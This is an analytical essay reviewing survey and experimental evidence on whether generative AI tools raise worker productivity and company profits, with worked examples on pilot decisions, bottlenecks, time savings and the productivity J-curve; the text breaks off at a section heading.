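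Nobody has good evidence on which of these obstacles stops the most projects. In S&P Global's late-2024 survey, the five most common challenges were confidence in accuracy, budgets, staff resistance, customer resistance and skills, each cited by 27% to 29% of respondents. In the NANDA survey, the main barrier was unwillingness to adopt new tools. Gartner blames a poor choice of projects. Survey answers depend a lot on the options listed and on respondents' jobs, since an engineer and a sales manager will remember the same failed project differently.

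The S&P Global survey offers a little evidence on what the more successful organisations do. When choosing projects, 54% of those with below-average failure rates considered whether the data was available, compared with 42% of those with above-average rates. The group with lower failure rates was also more likely to consider compliance and risk. Speed of delivery made no apparent difference. These are correlations, and well-run companies probably do many things better at once, but asking about the data before starting takes very little effort.

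### When stopping is the right decision

All of these figures count an abandoned pilot as a failure, though the point of a pilot is to find out whether to go on. A company might have four ideas that each cost $50,000 to test and $500,000 to put into production. One will return $1.5 million and the others nothing, and the company has to test them to find out which.

Suppose a company is considering four AI projects, and only one would produce any return, worth $1.5 million. If the company skips the pilots and puts all four into production, it spends $2 million and loses $500,000. If it tests all four and stops the three bad ones, it spends $200,000 on pilots and $500,000 on production, and comes out $800,000 ahead. Abandoning three of its four pilots would also put it among the 42% of companies that S&P Global found had abandoned most of their AI initiatives.

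The calculation only works if the company stops the right pilots. If it also stops the good idea because another department wouldn't share its data, it loses the $200,000 it spent on testing and never learns what it missed. The reason for stopping is therefore more informative than the rate. A pilot was useful if it ended because the tool made too many errors, cost more than the work it replaced, or duplicated a feature just added to the firm's existing software. If it ended because the security team had no time to review it, the company learns that the team lacks capacity, but not whether the tool works.

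Pilots that drag on can be worse than ones that are deployed or cancelled, since they use up money and staff time without leading to a decision. The companies that Gartner classed as high performers in 2026 regularly review their AI projects and stop or cut back the weak ones, and they reported positive returns on 81% of their initiatives. That figure is weaker evidence for stopping early than it looks, because Gartner used those same habits to define a high performer, and any company that drops its worst projects will have a better average among the rest.

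A decision to stop a pilot can also become outdated. If the insurer stopped in 2024 because the model mishandled unusual claims, a 2026 model might handle them correctly. Testing this would take an afternoon if somebody kept the test emails and the correct replies. If the insurer stopped because half its policies were scanned paper, it should first check whether a newer model can read the scans. A better model won't help if the other department still refuses to share the database.

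## What AI does to the speed and quality of work

When companies ask staff whether AI makes them faster or better at their jobs, the answers are usually positive. In McKinsey's survey, for instance, 80% of respondents reported higher personal productivity. Experiments have had more mixed results. Several found gains of roughly 15% to 25%, but in one, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI even though they believed it had sped them up.

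### Why random access is better evidence than asking

Someone who finishes a report in two hours with AI can only guess how long it would have taken without it, and people who like a tool may overestimate the time it saved. Comparing users with non-users is subject to selection effects, because the keenest or most capable workers may take up AI first.

Assigning access at random largely avoids both problems. If a company gives 500 licences to people chosen by lot from 1,000 volunteers, those with and without the tool should have similar skill, enthusiasm and workload on average, so a later difference in output probably comes from the tool. A company can also give everyone access at different dates and compare those who have the tool with those still waiting. This works nearly as well, provided that the order in which people get access is unrelated to how their performance would have changed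 without the tool.

Not everyone who gets a licence uses it, so researchers often estimate the effect on users like this:

effect on users = effect of offering access ÷ extra share of people who use the tool because of the offer

If offering a tool raises average output by 4%, and 40% of people take it up because of the offer, the average gain among those users is 10%, assuming the offer did nothing for everyone else. The 10% is the relevant figure for a worker deciding whether to try the tool, and the 4% is the relevant one for a firm that pays for a licence for everyone.

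### Customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer support workers for a Fortune 500 company that sells business software. Most worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small American businesses, in chats of about 40 minutes. The AI suggested replies and linked to technical documents, but workers could ignore it. Its developers had built it on GPT-3 and trained it further on the company's chats, giving extra weight to those of top performers.

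The company introduced the tool mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, about two years before ChatGPT. It had a limited budget and only two trainers, so people on the same team got access at different times. With the tool, staff resolved 0.30 more chats an hour, a 15% increase from 1.97. Chats were 3.7 minutes shorter, and staff handled more of them at once. Customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved barely changed.

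Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that the tool increased the number of chats resolved per hour by 15%, after allowing for time, location, differences between individuals and their length of service. When they allowed only for time and location, the gain was 24%. A simple comparison gives a gap of 47%, since staff with the tool resolved 2.5 chats an hour and those who never got it resolved 1.7, but the people who got the tool were already resolving 2.0 before they had it.

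Managers chose who went to training first, so the order of access wasn't random. As a check, the researchers used the date when a worker's company, office and team first got the tool, which the worker's own performance is less likely to have influenced. With this method, they estimated a gain of 0.55 chats an hour, or 28%. The true effect may therefore be well above 15%, and the results are hard to explain without some real gain.

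Most of the gain went to weaker and newer staff. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more chats an hour, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. Workers with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as workers with more than six months' experience who didn't. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the AI passed on the habits of the best staff, who therefore had little to learn from it. The best staff also solved slightly fewer problems and got slightly lower satisfaction scores with the tool, perhaps because they accepted adequate suggestions when they could have written something better.

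When the tool was down, people who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before they started using it. They had apparently learned from it, though outages were rare and the estimates are noisy.

GPT-3 is obsolete, so the 15% isn't a reliable estimate of what a company would gain from a support tool it buys today. The pattern across workers may not hold either, since a much stronger model could also help the experts.

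### Software

Many software studies count pull requests. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review, usually by a colleague, before it is added to the main program, or "merged."

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three experiments with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Microsoft offered it to a random half of 1,746 developers in September 2022. Accenture ran a similar trial with 320 developers in Southeast Asia from July 2023, and an unnamed electronics manufacturer invited 3,054 developers in random order that autumn. Developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests a week.

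The 26% estimate has a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%. Output varied enormously from week to week, and developers at Microsoft completed no pull requests in 63% of weeks. Take-up there was also slow. Only 8.5% of those offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks, and reminders in February 2023 raised that to 42.5%. Microsoft gave the comparison group access soon afterwards. The 26% is the effect on developers who used the tool, so the effect of offering it was smaller.

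Less experienced developers were more likely to adopt Copilot and gained more from it. Two of the study's six authors worked at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, the company that makes Copilot. The tool's age is now a bigger limitation, because in 2022 and 2023 Copilot mostly completed the code a developer was typing, whereas current agents can write and test whole features.

METR's first trial had the opposite result. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks that needed doing, each about two hours long, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each one. They completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code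 editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought AI had cut their time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of nearly 40%.

Screen recordings show that some of the time went to writing prompts, waiting for the AI's answers and reviewing them. Developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. The projects were also difficult for an AI tool of that time because they averaged more than a million lines of code, had strict standards, and depended on a lot of unwritten knowledge that only the developers had.

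Sixteen people is a small sample, and Becker and colleagues warn against generalising to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might have helped a great deal. But because the developers defined each task before random assignment, they couldn't appear more productive just by splitting the same work into more pieces, as they could if the study had counted pull requests.

### Testing coding agents

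METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. By then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more). The new recruits took an estimated 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on speed in either group.

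METR thinks these estimates are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants told METR they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it, the kind of task that would have shown a large gain. Another didn't finish any of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

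METR had also cut developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they struggled to say how long each task had taken.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) adjusts for the missing tasks and people with assumptions that deliberately favour AI, and gets a speed-up of about 20%, compared with 6% in the unadjusted data. This suggests that selection would have to be very severe to hide a doubling of speed, although the 20% figure is neither a best guess nor an upper limit. The refusals show that developers value the tools, but this might be because the tools make work less tiring, even when they don't make it much faster.

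Some of the best evidence on agents from 2026 comes from a non-randomized study at Microsoft. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) followed engineers from January to April as the company rolled out Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Using the output of colleagues who never adopted either agent as a baseline, they estimated that active engineers who used one in the first week of the rollout merged 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%).

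People who try a new tool in its first week are unusual, and they might have done more work that spring even without it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues tested their method by repeating the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025, and found a change of −1.1%, close to the expected zero. This makes a flaw in the method less likely, but something else may still have changed for the adopters in January. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a drop small enough that it could be due to chance.

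These engineers already had older versions of Copilot, so the 24% is a gain over earlier AI tools, which is an unusual comparison. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) notes that earlier field experiments compared having AI with not having it. Those experiments can't show how much a better model adds.

Two other results from Microsoft need more caution. Engineers merged 50% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on at least five days than in weeks when they didn't use one, but they also have more reason to use an agent in weeks when they do more coding. The increase was 25% in weeks when engineers used Copilot CLI and 11% in weeks when they used Claude Code, but different engineers used the two tools, and the researchers work for Microsoft, which owns Copilot.

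### More code and better code

Pull requests can increase more than useful work does. At Anthropic, contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Kwa still estimates that researchers' output more than doubled if each line of code is worth as much as before, but some colleagues at METR disagree.

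To avoid relying on line counts, the research group Epoch AI asked AI models how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change to OpenAI's Codex program without AI. By these estimates, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on a small but growing share of days. AI models made the estimates, and AI helped write the code, so I would not put much weight on the exact figures.

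Studies of quality have also found mixed results. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) follows 37,623 pull requests from five coding agents and comparable human contributors through 90 days of maintenance. The agents' code had fewer signs of security problems than the human code, and none of the five agents' code needed more maintenance per line than human code. Developers later reversed changes by Codex half as often as human changes, but reversed changes by Devin 1.3 times as often. Developers may give agents easier jobs, which would make all five agents' results look better.

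Results inside companies look worse. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Individual output had risen by May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster. A larger volume of code could explain the rise in bugs per developer, but not the rise in incidents per pull request, unless the pull requests also got bigger. These trends have no comparison group, so AI may not be the only cause.

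### Office work

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger experiment with Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant inside Word, Outlook and Teams. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms gave it to a random half of 7,137 workers. Microsoft's software recorded how long people spent on email, meetings and documents, but the researchers couldn't see what anyone wrote.

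In the November 2025 version of the paper, workers who used Copilot spent two fewer hours a week on email. In the May 2025 version, the average person with a licence saved 1.3 hours (confidence interval about 0.9 to 1.7) out of nearly 12 hours of email a week, while people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks saved 3.6 hours. The 1.3-hour figure is the most useful for a firm that buys licences for everyone. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of the experiment, reports a saving of half an hour, but that counts only time spent reading email.

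The software also counted short gaps between emails as email time. Copilot users handled their email in fewer sessions, so part of the saving may come from checking it less often. They replied to about as many conversations as before.

Time in meetings didn't change, even though people used Copilot most in Teams. The number of documents they completed hardly changed either. Dillon et al. suggest workers can change how they handle their own inbox but need their colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting, and few of those colleagues had Copilot. Use varied widely between firms, with 6% of licence holders using Copilot in the average week at one firm and 75% at another. Three of the four authors worked at Microsoft, and they studied Copilot in its first year.

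In its *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* in late 2024, the UK Government gave licences to 20,000 staff at 12 public bodies. Staff reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, according to *UK Government Trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot Shows Promising Productivity Gains* (Werner, 2025). Microsoft reports that more than 80% didn't want to give Copilot up.

One of the 12, the Department for Business and Trade, also evaluated its own 1,000 licences. About 70% went to volunteers and the rest to randomly selected staff, and only around 300 people agreed to let the department analyse their data, according to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*. The evaluators used diaries, interviews, observed exercises and usage records, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK*.

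Copilot saved staff at the Department for Business and Trade a little time on most tasks, especially writing, but scheduling and making images took longer, Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) reports. Sometimes the output was poor, or people took on an extra task only because they had Copilot. The department found no evidence that the saved time had improved productivity, and staff without licences hadn't noticed their colleagues getting more done. But the evaluation couldn't estimate what would have happened without Copilot, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement and is weak evidence that Copilot doesn't work.

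### How far people misjudge the time they save

The developers in METR's first trial could generally tell which tasks would take longer, but they misjudged how AI affected the time needed. Their forecasts were fairly well correlated with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). Some said that AI made the work less effortful, which may have made it seem quicker.

In a later survey, METR (2026) asked people how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, while median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. The gap makes sense if people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Looking back, respondents thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time METR was measuring a slowdown among other developers. METR's own staff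 gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about that result.

Some self-reported time savings are plausible. British civil servants reported saving 26 minutes a day, or a little over two hours a week, which is close to what Dillon and colleagues measured for email alone. Self-reports are probably more accurate for short, familiar tasks that people do many times a week than for a two-hour programming job they do once.

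### Why the results differ

| Study | Tool | Comparison | Result with AI | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | GPT-3 assistant, 2020–21 | Staggered access | 15% more chats resolved an hour | 28% by another method |
| Cui and colleagues | GitHub Copilot, 2022–23 | Random access | 26% more pull requests among users | 6% to 46% |
| Dillon and colleagues | Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2023–24 | Random access | 1.3 fewer hours of email a week per licence | 0.9 to 1.7 hours |
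| Becker and colleagues | Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7, early 2025 | Coin toss for each task | 19% more time | 2% to 39% more |
| METR, returning developers | Tools from August 2025 on, including agents | Random choice for each task | 18% less time | 38% less to 9% more |
| METR, new developers | The same | The same | 4% less time | 15% less to 9% more |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Claude Code and Copilot CLI, early 2026 | Adopters and non-adopters | 24% more merged pull requests | 14.5% to 33.7% |

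Companies can now buy better models than any in the table. But the age of the tools doesn't fully explain why the results differ, since the 2020 tool produced a clear gain and the early-2025 tool produced a loss.

Part of the explanation is the time it takes to ask for an answer and check it. Suppose a job takes an hour by hand, and it takes 20 minutes to instruct the AI and check its draft. If the draft is useless, the worker starts again. When 70% of drafts are good, the job takes 38 minutes on average (20 + 30% of 60). When only 30% are good, it takes 62 minutes, and the worker would have been better off without AI. In general, AI saves time only if

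share of good drafts > time to ask and check ÷ time to do the job by hand

In this example, a third of the drafts have to be good. If an expert could do the job in half an hour and checking took the same time as before, two thirds would have to be good. This may largely explain why new support staff gained and developers who knew their projects thoroughly did not. A better model raises the share of good drafts. Checking time may also fall if people learn when they can safely check less.

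Laboratory tasks tend to be short, self-contained and easy to check, and the gains from AI are often larger there. Becker and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which developers using Copilot built a very basic web server 56% faster. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, summarise another in which 758 consultants used GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, they completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and improved the quality of their work by over 40%. On tasks beyond its abilities, using it could make their work worse.

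Cruces and colleagues ran an experiment in late 2025 with 1,174 adults in Argentina, who had to diagnose a business problem and write to their boss about it. With GPT-4.1, the performance gap between people with more and less education shrank by about three quarters. The task required no knowledge of a particular company, which probably helped the less educated group.

Experienced workers sometimes gain more than novices. Cruces and colleagues also cite a study of more than 160,000 software developers in which the gains went mainly to experienced ones. Beginners benefit when AI supplies knowledge they lack, but experts are usually better at noticing when AI is wrong.

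### From a faster task to a better firm

Of these results, the customer support one comes closest to showing a gain for the company, because it covers most of the job and includes a check on quality. If staff resolve 15% more chats an hour, the company can handle the same number of chats with 13% fewer staff hours (1 ÷ 1.15 = 0.87). The experiment doesn't show whether the company cut hours or what it paid for the tool.

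Pull requests are a less direct measure of a firm's output. If an engineer spends ten hours of a 40-hour week writing code and AI halves that time, the engineer saves five hours, or 12.5% of the week. If colleagues then spend two more hours reviewing the extra code, the team saves only three. An experiment that compares individuals can miss the extra review time. It can even overstate AI's benefit if the reviewers are in the comparison group and get less of their own work done.

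In the case of email, Dillon and colleagues found that people with Copilot had more uninterrupted time, but did not find that they used it to produce more. Danish records show no measurable effect of chatbots on workers' earnings or hours.

Few experiments measure profit directly. Cruces and colleagues describe one in which researchers gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business assistant and tracked their revenues and profits. Neither changed significantly on average, but entrepreneurs who were already doing well did better, and those who were doing badly did worse.

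## Why time saved may not become profit

Several experiments found that AI sped up the task the researchers timed, but an employer may still earn nothing extra. Staff may spend few of their hours on that task, or fill the freed time with work that brings in no money. Colleagues may have to fix the AI's output. Another step in the process may have been causing the delay, or competitors with the same tools may force prices down.

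### How many hours AI affects

*AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,275 American workers in the summer of 2026. More than half didn't use AI for work even once a month. A third used it at least monthly and said it saved them an hour or more a week. 8% of workers accounted for half of all the hours saved.

The time saved also varies widely by industry. In information and technology, 74% of workers said AI saved them at least an hour a week, compared with 26% in health care and social assistance and 20% in hospitality or service. A hotel whose staff mostly clean rooms and serve food can't save much of its payroll with a writing tool.

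These are workers' own estimates from a non-random online sample. People who answer online surveys may use AI more than other workers do, so the true savings could be smaller.

The concentration of time savings may help employers. If one person saves eight hours a week, a manager can give that person another day's work. If eight people save an hour each, the total is the same but much harder to use.

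### What people do with the time

The most detailed evidence on this comes from Denmark. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed workers in late 2023 and again in late 2024, covering 11 occupations where chatbots should matter most, including accountants, software developers, customer support staff and teachers. They linked the answers, about 25,000 complete responses in each round, to official monthly records of each person's earnings, hours and occupation, so they didn't have to rely on workers' memories for those outcomes.

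*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), an early version of the study, found that users saved an average of 2.8% of their work hours, or about an hour a week. Experiments in some of the same occupations had found gains of more than 15%. Humlum and Vestergaard think the savings were smaller partly because the experiments focused on jobs with the largest gains, and partly because many workers lack the support that participants in experiments get. An experiment may also time a single task, whereas the 2.8% is a share of all working hours.

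In the latest version of the study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard 2026), 85% of users said they put the saved time into other job tasks, and about 30% said they spent more time on the task they had sped up. Fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. So employers seem to get most of the time back, but whether they earn anything from it depends on what the other tasks are worth.

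AI created some of those tasks. Among users whose employers had not promoted chatbots, 8% had taken on new tasks because of them, and the share was roughly twice as high among users whose employers had promoted them. About 35% of the new AI-related work was checking AI output or making sure its use met ethical and legal standards. Another 26% was fitting AI into the workplace.

Some of the work AI creates falls on people who don't use it. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported extra work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to students' use of it. A survey of time saved that covers only AI users will miss this work.

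Employers may also respond by asking for more work. In a survey by Lazer and colleagues, 66% of workers who said almost everyone at their workplace uses AI reported that their employer had expected more work from them since AI became available, compared with 25% of those who said only a few people use it. Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026) describes an analysis of 9,140 office workers by the software company ActivTrak, in which AI users' workdays spanned up to 90 minutes longer. This is weak evidence that AI lengthens working hours, because busy people may have more reason to use AI and a longer day can include longer breaks.

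### Pay, hours and hiring in Denmark

Danish chatbot users earn more than similar people who don't use chatbots, by about 9% if their employer encourages use and 4% if it doesn't, but they already earned more before ChatGPT existed. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared how much each group's earnings changed after November 2022, a method called difference-in-differences.

They found no effect on earnings or hours. With records up to December 2024, they could rule out average effects larger than 2%. The 2025 version, with records up to June 2024, ruled out effects larger than 1%. The estimates still centred on zero, so the wider range doesn't mean that an effect had started to appear. They found no detectable effect on earnings even among people who used chatbots daily or said they saved more than an hour a day. When asked, 97.7% of users said chatbots hadn't affected their pay.

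Chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. People often change occupation because the new job pays better, so chatbots may have contributed little to the faster growth.

The result on pay leaves open whether employers gained. Higher wages would have left less of the saved time's value for profit, but the 2025 version estimated that only 3% to 7% of workers' productivity gains reached their pay, so employers could have kept nearly all of the rest. The study can't show whether they did, because its data on company finances ended in 2022.

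Total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbots also changed no differently from hours elsewhere, and again the study rules out effects larger than 2%. But this estimate is too imprecise to show that employers wasted the saved time. According to the 2025 version, 83% of workers had used chatbots where employers encouraged it, compared with 47% where they didn't. If users save 2.8% of their hours, workplaces that encouraged chatbots would save only about 1% more of their total hours than the others (36 percentage points × 2.8%). Employers could have cut staff hours by the full amount saved without the study detecting it.

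*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a later Danish study, did find a difference in staffing. It estimated each firm's employment trend from 2021 and 2022, then followed the firms that first used AI in 2023. Relative to firms that didn't use AI, the adopters' employment was about 6% below trend after two years and 11% below by late 2025.

The whole decline came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired fewer people rather than laying anyone off. Employment fell 25% below trend in the occupations most exposed to AI and 7% below trend in others, but wages didn't change.

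Lower hiring could have turned saved hours into money at the invented firm with 1,000 staff. But Bonin and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the decline, and two years is a short time for estimating a trend. Firms that hired unusually fast in 2021 and 2022 might have slowed down anyway. About half of the adopters also said AI had not yet been profitable.

The two Danish studies partly disagree, since Bonin and colleagues' 6% is well outside the range that Humlum and Vestergaard found. Humlum and Vestergaard compared workplaces where staff in exposed occupations said the employer encouraged chatbots with workplaces where it didn't, while Bonin and colleagues compared firms by whether they used AI at all. Humlum and Vestergaard's data also ended a year earlier, and the gap that Bonin and colleagues found nearly doubled in that additional year.

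### Work that colleagues have to repair

In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the coaching company BetterUp introduced the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks polished but has little substance (Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025)). An employee may save an hour by having AI write a ten-page memo, but a colleague may then spend two hours working out what it means.

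The researchers surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers, and 40% said they had received workslop in the past month. Fortune (2025) reports that just under half of it passed between colleagues at the same level, while 18% of respondents had received it from people who reported to them and 16% from managers or others above them. Each case took almost two hours to deal with. Entrepreneur's *AI-Generated Workslop Is a $9 Million Productivity Problem, Say Stanford Researchers* puts the cost at $186 a month, based on respondents' salaries.

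BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* puts the cost of workslop at $186 per person each month, or $9 million a year for an organisation of 10,000. The $186 seems to apply only to the 40% of employees who received workslop, since that gives about $9 million a year, while applying it to all employees would give $22 million. The average across all employees would then be about $75 a month.

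Even at $75, the invented firm would lose staff time worth $900,000 a year, more than half of the $1.5 million worth that AI saves it, though neither figure is cash.

The survey is a weak basis for a precise cost estimate. Recipients had to guess whether AI had produced the work and remember how long they spent on it. People also sent each other bad work before ChatGPT, so some of those two hours would have been lost even without AI. And BetterUp sells coaching to employers, who are more likely to buy it if they think they have a problem.

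Other surveys contain similar complaints. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9%) described AI as moving work to the recipient. One was angry at colleagues who send AI-generated documents with a note asking the reader to check them. In *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), a survey of software developers, frequent AI users reported delivering more code changes per day, but some participants said reviewers then had to find the bugs. Workslop is a problem in some workplaces, but none of these surveys measured how long people spent fixing it.

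### Gains that go to customers

Suppose a translation agency charges $100 for a job that costs it $80. AI cuts the cost to $64, so its profit per job rises from $20 to $36. Then rival agencies buy the same tool and undercut one another. Once the price falls to $84, the agency again makes $20 per job, and its customers get the whole $16 saving.

The agency's accounts would show no gain in profit per job, but the agency was still right to buy the tool. Without it, the agency would have to charge $84 for jobs that cost it $80. A comparison with last year's profit therefore understates the return on AI in a competitive industry, because a firm that doesn't adopt AI can no longer earn that profit.

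There is little direct evidence on how much of the gain from generative AI has gone to customers. Peck cites data from Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, showing that profit margins have been flat at S&P 500 companies outside the seven largest technology firms. Slok concludes that AI has had no financial payoff there. But one would also expect flat margins if companies had cut their costs and then their prices. Distinguishing between these explanations would require comparing prices and unit costs at the same firms before and after they adopted AI.

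### When another step sets the pace

If a share *s* of a process becomes *k* times faster and everything else takes as long as before, then

new total time ÷ old total time = (1 − s) + s/k

If coding takes up 25% of the time needed to release a software product, and AI makes coding twice as fast, the total time falls by 12.5%. Even if coding took no time, the saving would be only 25%.

Consultancies' estimates of coding's share vary. Bain's *Technology Report* puts writing and testing code at about 25% to 35% of the time from the first idea to launch, based on surveys of developer teams. BCG's *The Art of Scaling GenAI in Software* puts coding alone at 10% to 15%. The table shows the time saving each estimate implies.

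| Share of total time spent on coding | Coding twice as fast | Coding ten times as fast | Coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 9% | 10% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 22.5% | 25% |
| 35% | 17.5% | 31.5% | 35% |

If coding takes up 10% of working time, a tool that makes it ten times as fast saves 9% of the total, less than the 12.5% saved by a tool that doubles coding speed when coding takes up 25%. Better models raise *k*, the factor by which coding speeds up, but further increases eventually save little additional time.

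The formula can be too optimistic, because faster coding may slow down other steps. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 data from Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers. Teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests but completed only 21% more tasks, and their review time rose by 91%. If review had taken 10% of the release time, that increase would add 9.1 points to the total and shrink the 12.5% saving to 3.4%. High-adoption teams may differ from others in other ways, so AI didn't necessarily cause the longer review time.

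A bottleneck can also limit how much work a team finishes. If programmers can write 20 changes a week and reviewers can check 15, the team releases 15. If AI lets the programmers write 40, the team still releases 15, and the review queue grows by 25 changes a week instead of 5.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows developers at one company for 28 months, during which they were told to double their output and AI tools came to write most of their code. It cites earlier research in which the extra output left a shrinking group of experienced reviewers to handle maintenance. One developer quoted in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said they could spend eight hours a day on reviews alone.

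Most developers surveyed in *Level Up!* had also tried using AI to review code, and 79% of those who did used it to understand changes or guide their reading. The survey's results don't support the idea that AI review removes the extra difficulty. But developers with the most to review may also be the most likely to ask AI for help, so AI review could be useful even if the correlations don't show it.

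### Redesigning the work

A company can deal with a bottleneck by changing the process around the AI tool. For example, a software team might let AI-checked changes to low-risk pages go live without human review and keep its reviewers for the payment system. Someone then has to decide what counts as low risk and take the blame if a change goes wrong.

Executives now often give this as the reason for poor results. At the dinner Peck attended, some said that companies might have to redesign entire workflows to benefit from AI. Rob Hornby, co-chief executive of the consulting firm AlixPartners, told Peck that putting technology into an organisation has never been enough to transform it.

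Liability is another obstacle. Banks worry about hacks, and about having to pay if an AI agent uses a customer's account to buy something the customer doesn't want. According to Hornby, companies that think they might be liable are stopping such projects. That may be sensible, so a company can forgo the gain from AI even if no one resisted change.

In its filing to go public, Anthropic, which sells the Claude models, named organisations' natural resistance to change as an obstacle to its growth. Boards are losing patience. Jeff Christian, who runs an executive recruiting firm, says some companies are replacing 20% to 30% of their leadership teams over AI.

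All three stand to gain from this explanation. AlixPartners is getting more business from companies that want help with AI, Christian recruits executives, and Anthropic benefits if the blame falls on its customers' habits rather than its product.

The Danish data offer some independent support. Where employers encouraged staff to use chatbots, supplied a company version and provided training, 28% of workers used chatbots daily, compared with 7% where employers did none of these. Workers with all three were also the most likely to report large time savings. But enthusiastic employers may have staff who would have used chatbots anyway, and training people isn't the same as redesigning their work. Even at these workplaces, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or employment.

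### The productivity J-curve

Redesigning a work process costs money before it brings any in. Suppose a firm has 100 staff and sells $10 million worth of goods a year. For one year, it diverts the equivalent of five employees' time from normal work to training and planning a new process. Sales drop to $9.5 million, so sales per employee fall by 5%. The next year, everyone is back to normal work, and the new process raises sales to $10.6 million. Sales per employee are now 6% above where they started and nearly 12% above the previous year.

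The firm's accounts record the five salaries as an ordinary cost, although the money bought something that will last. Economists call such assets intangible capital, which includes skills, redesigned processes and software that a firm builds for itself.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains how intangible capital distorts productivity statistics. When companies start to build this capital, statisticians count the staff and equipment used to build it but not the capital itself, so measured productivity is too low. Later, when the capital helps to produce ordinary goods, measured productivity is too high because statisticians count the extra output but not the capital. A graph of the error over time dips and then rises, roughly like a J.

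In simplified form, for total factor productivity (TFP):

measured TFP growth ≈ true TFP growth − (a × growth in intangible investment) + (b × growth in intangible capital)

Here *a* is the year's unmeasured intangible investment as a share of output, and *b* is the share of output that existing intangible capital earns. In this invented example, true TFP grows by 1% a year throughout:

| | Early year | Later year |
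|---|---|---|
| a | 4% | 5% |
| Growth in intangible investment | 25% | 0% |
| b | 5% | 8% |
| Growth in intangible capital | 8% | 10% |
| Measured TFP growth | 1% − 1% + 0.4% = 0.4% | 1% − 0% + 0.8% = 1.8% |

The official figures would show a slump followed by a boom, though the true rate never changed.

When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied their method to computers, counting the intangible investment that went with hardware and software, they found that American TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official level. This is good evidence that the error can be large, but it concerns an earlier technology. Researchers have also looked for the pattern in company data. *Unveiling the J-curve*, by Bijnens, Konings and Putseys, for example, uses data from Belgian firms.

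### What would count against the J-curve

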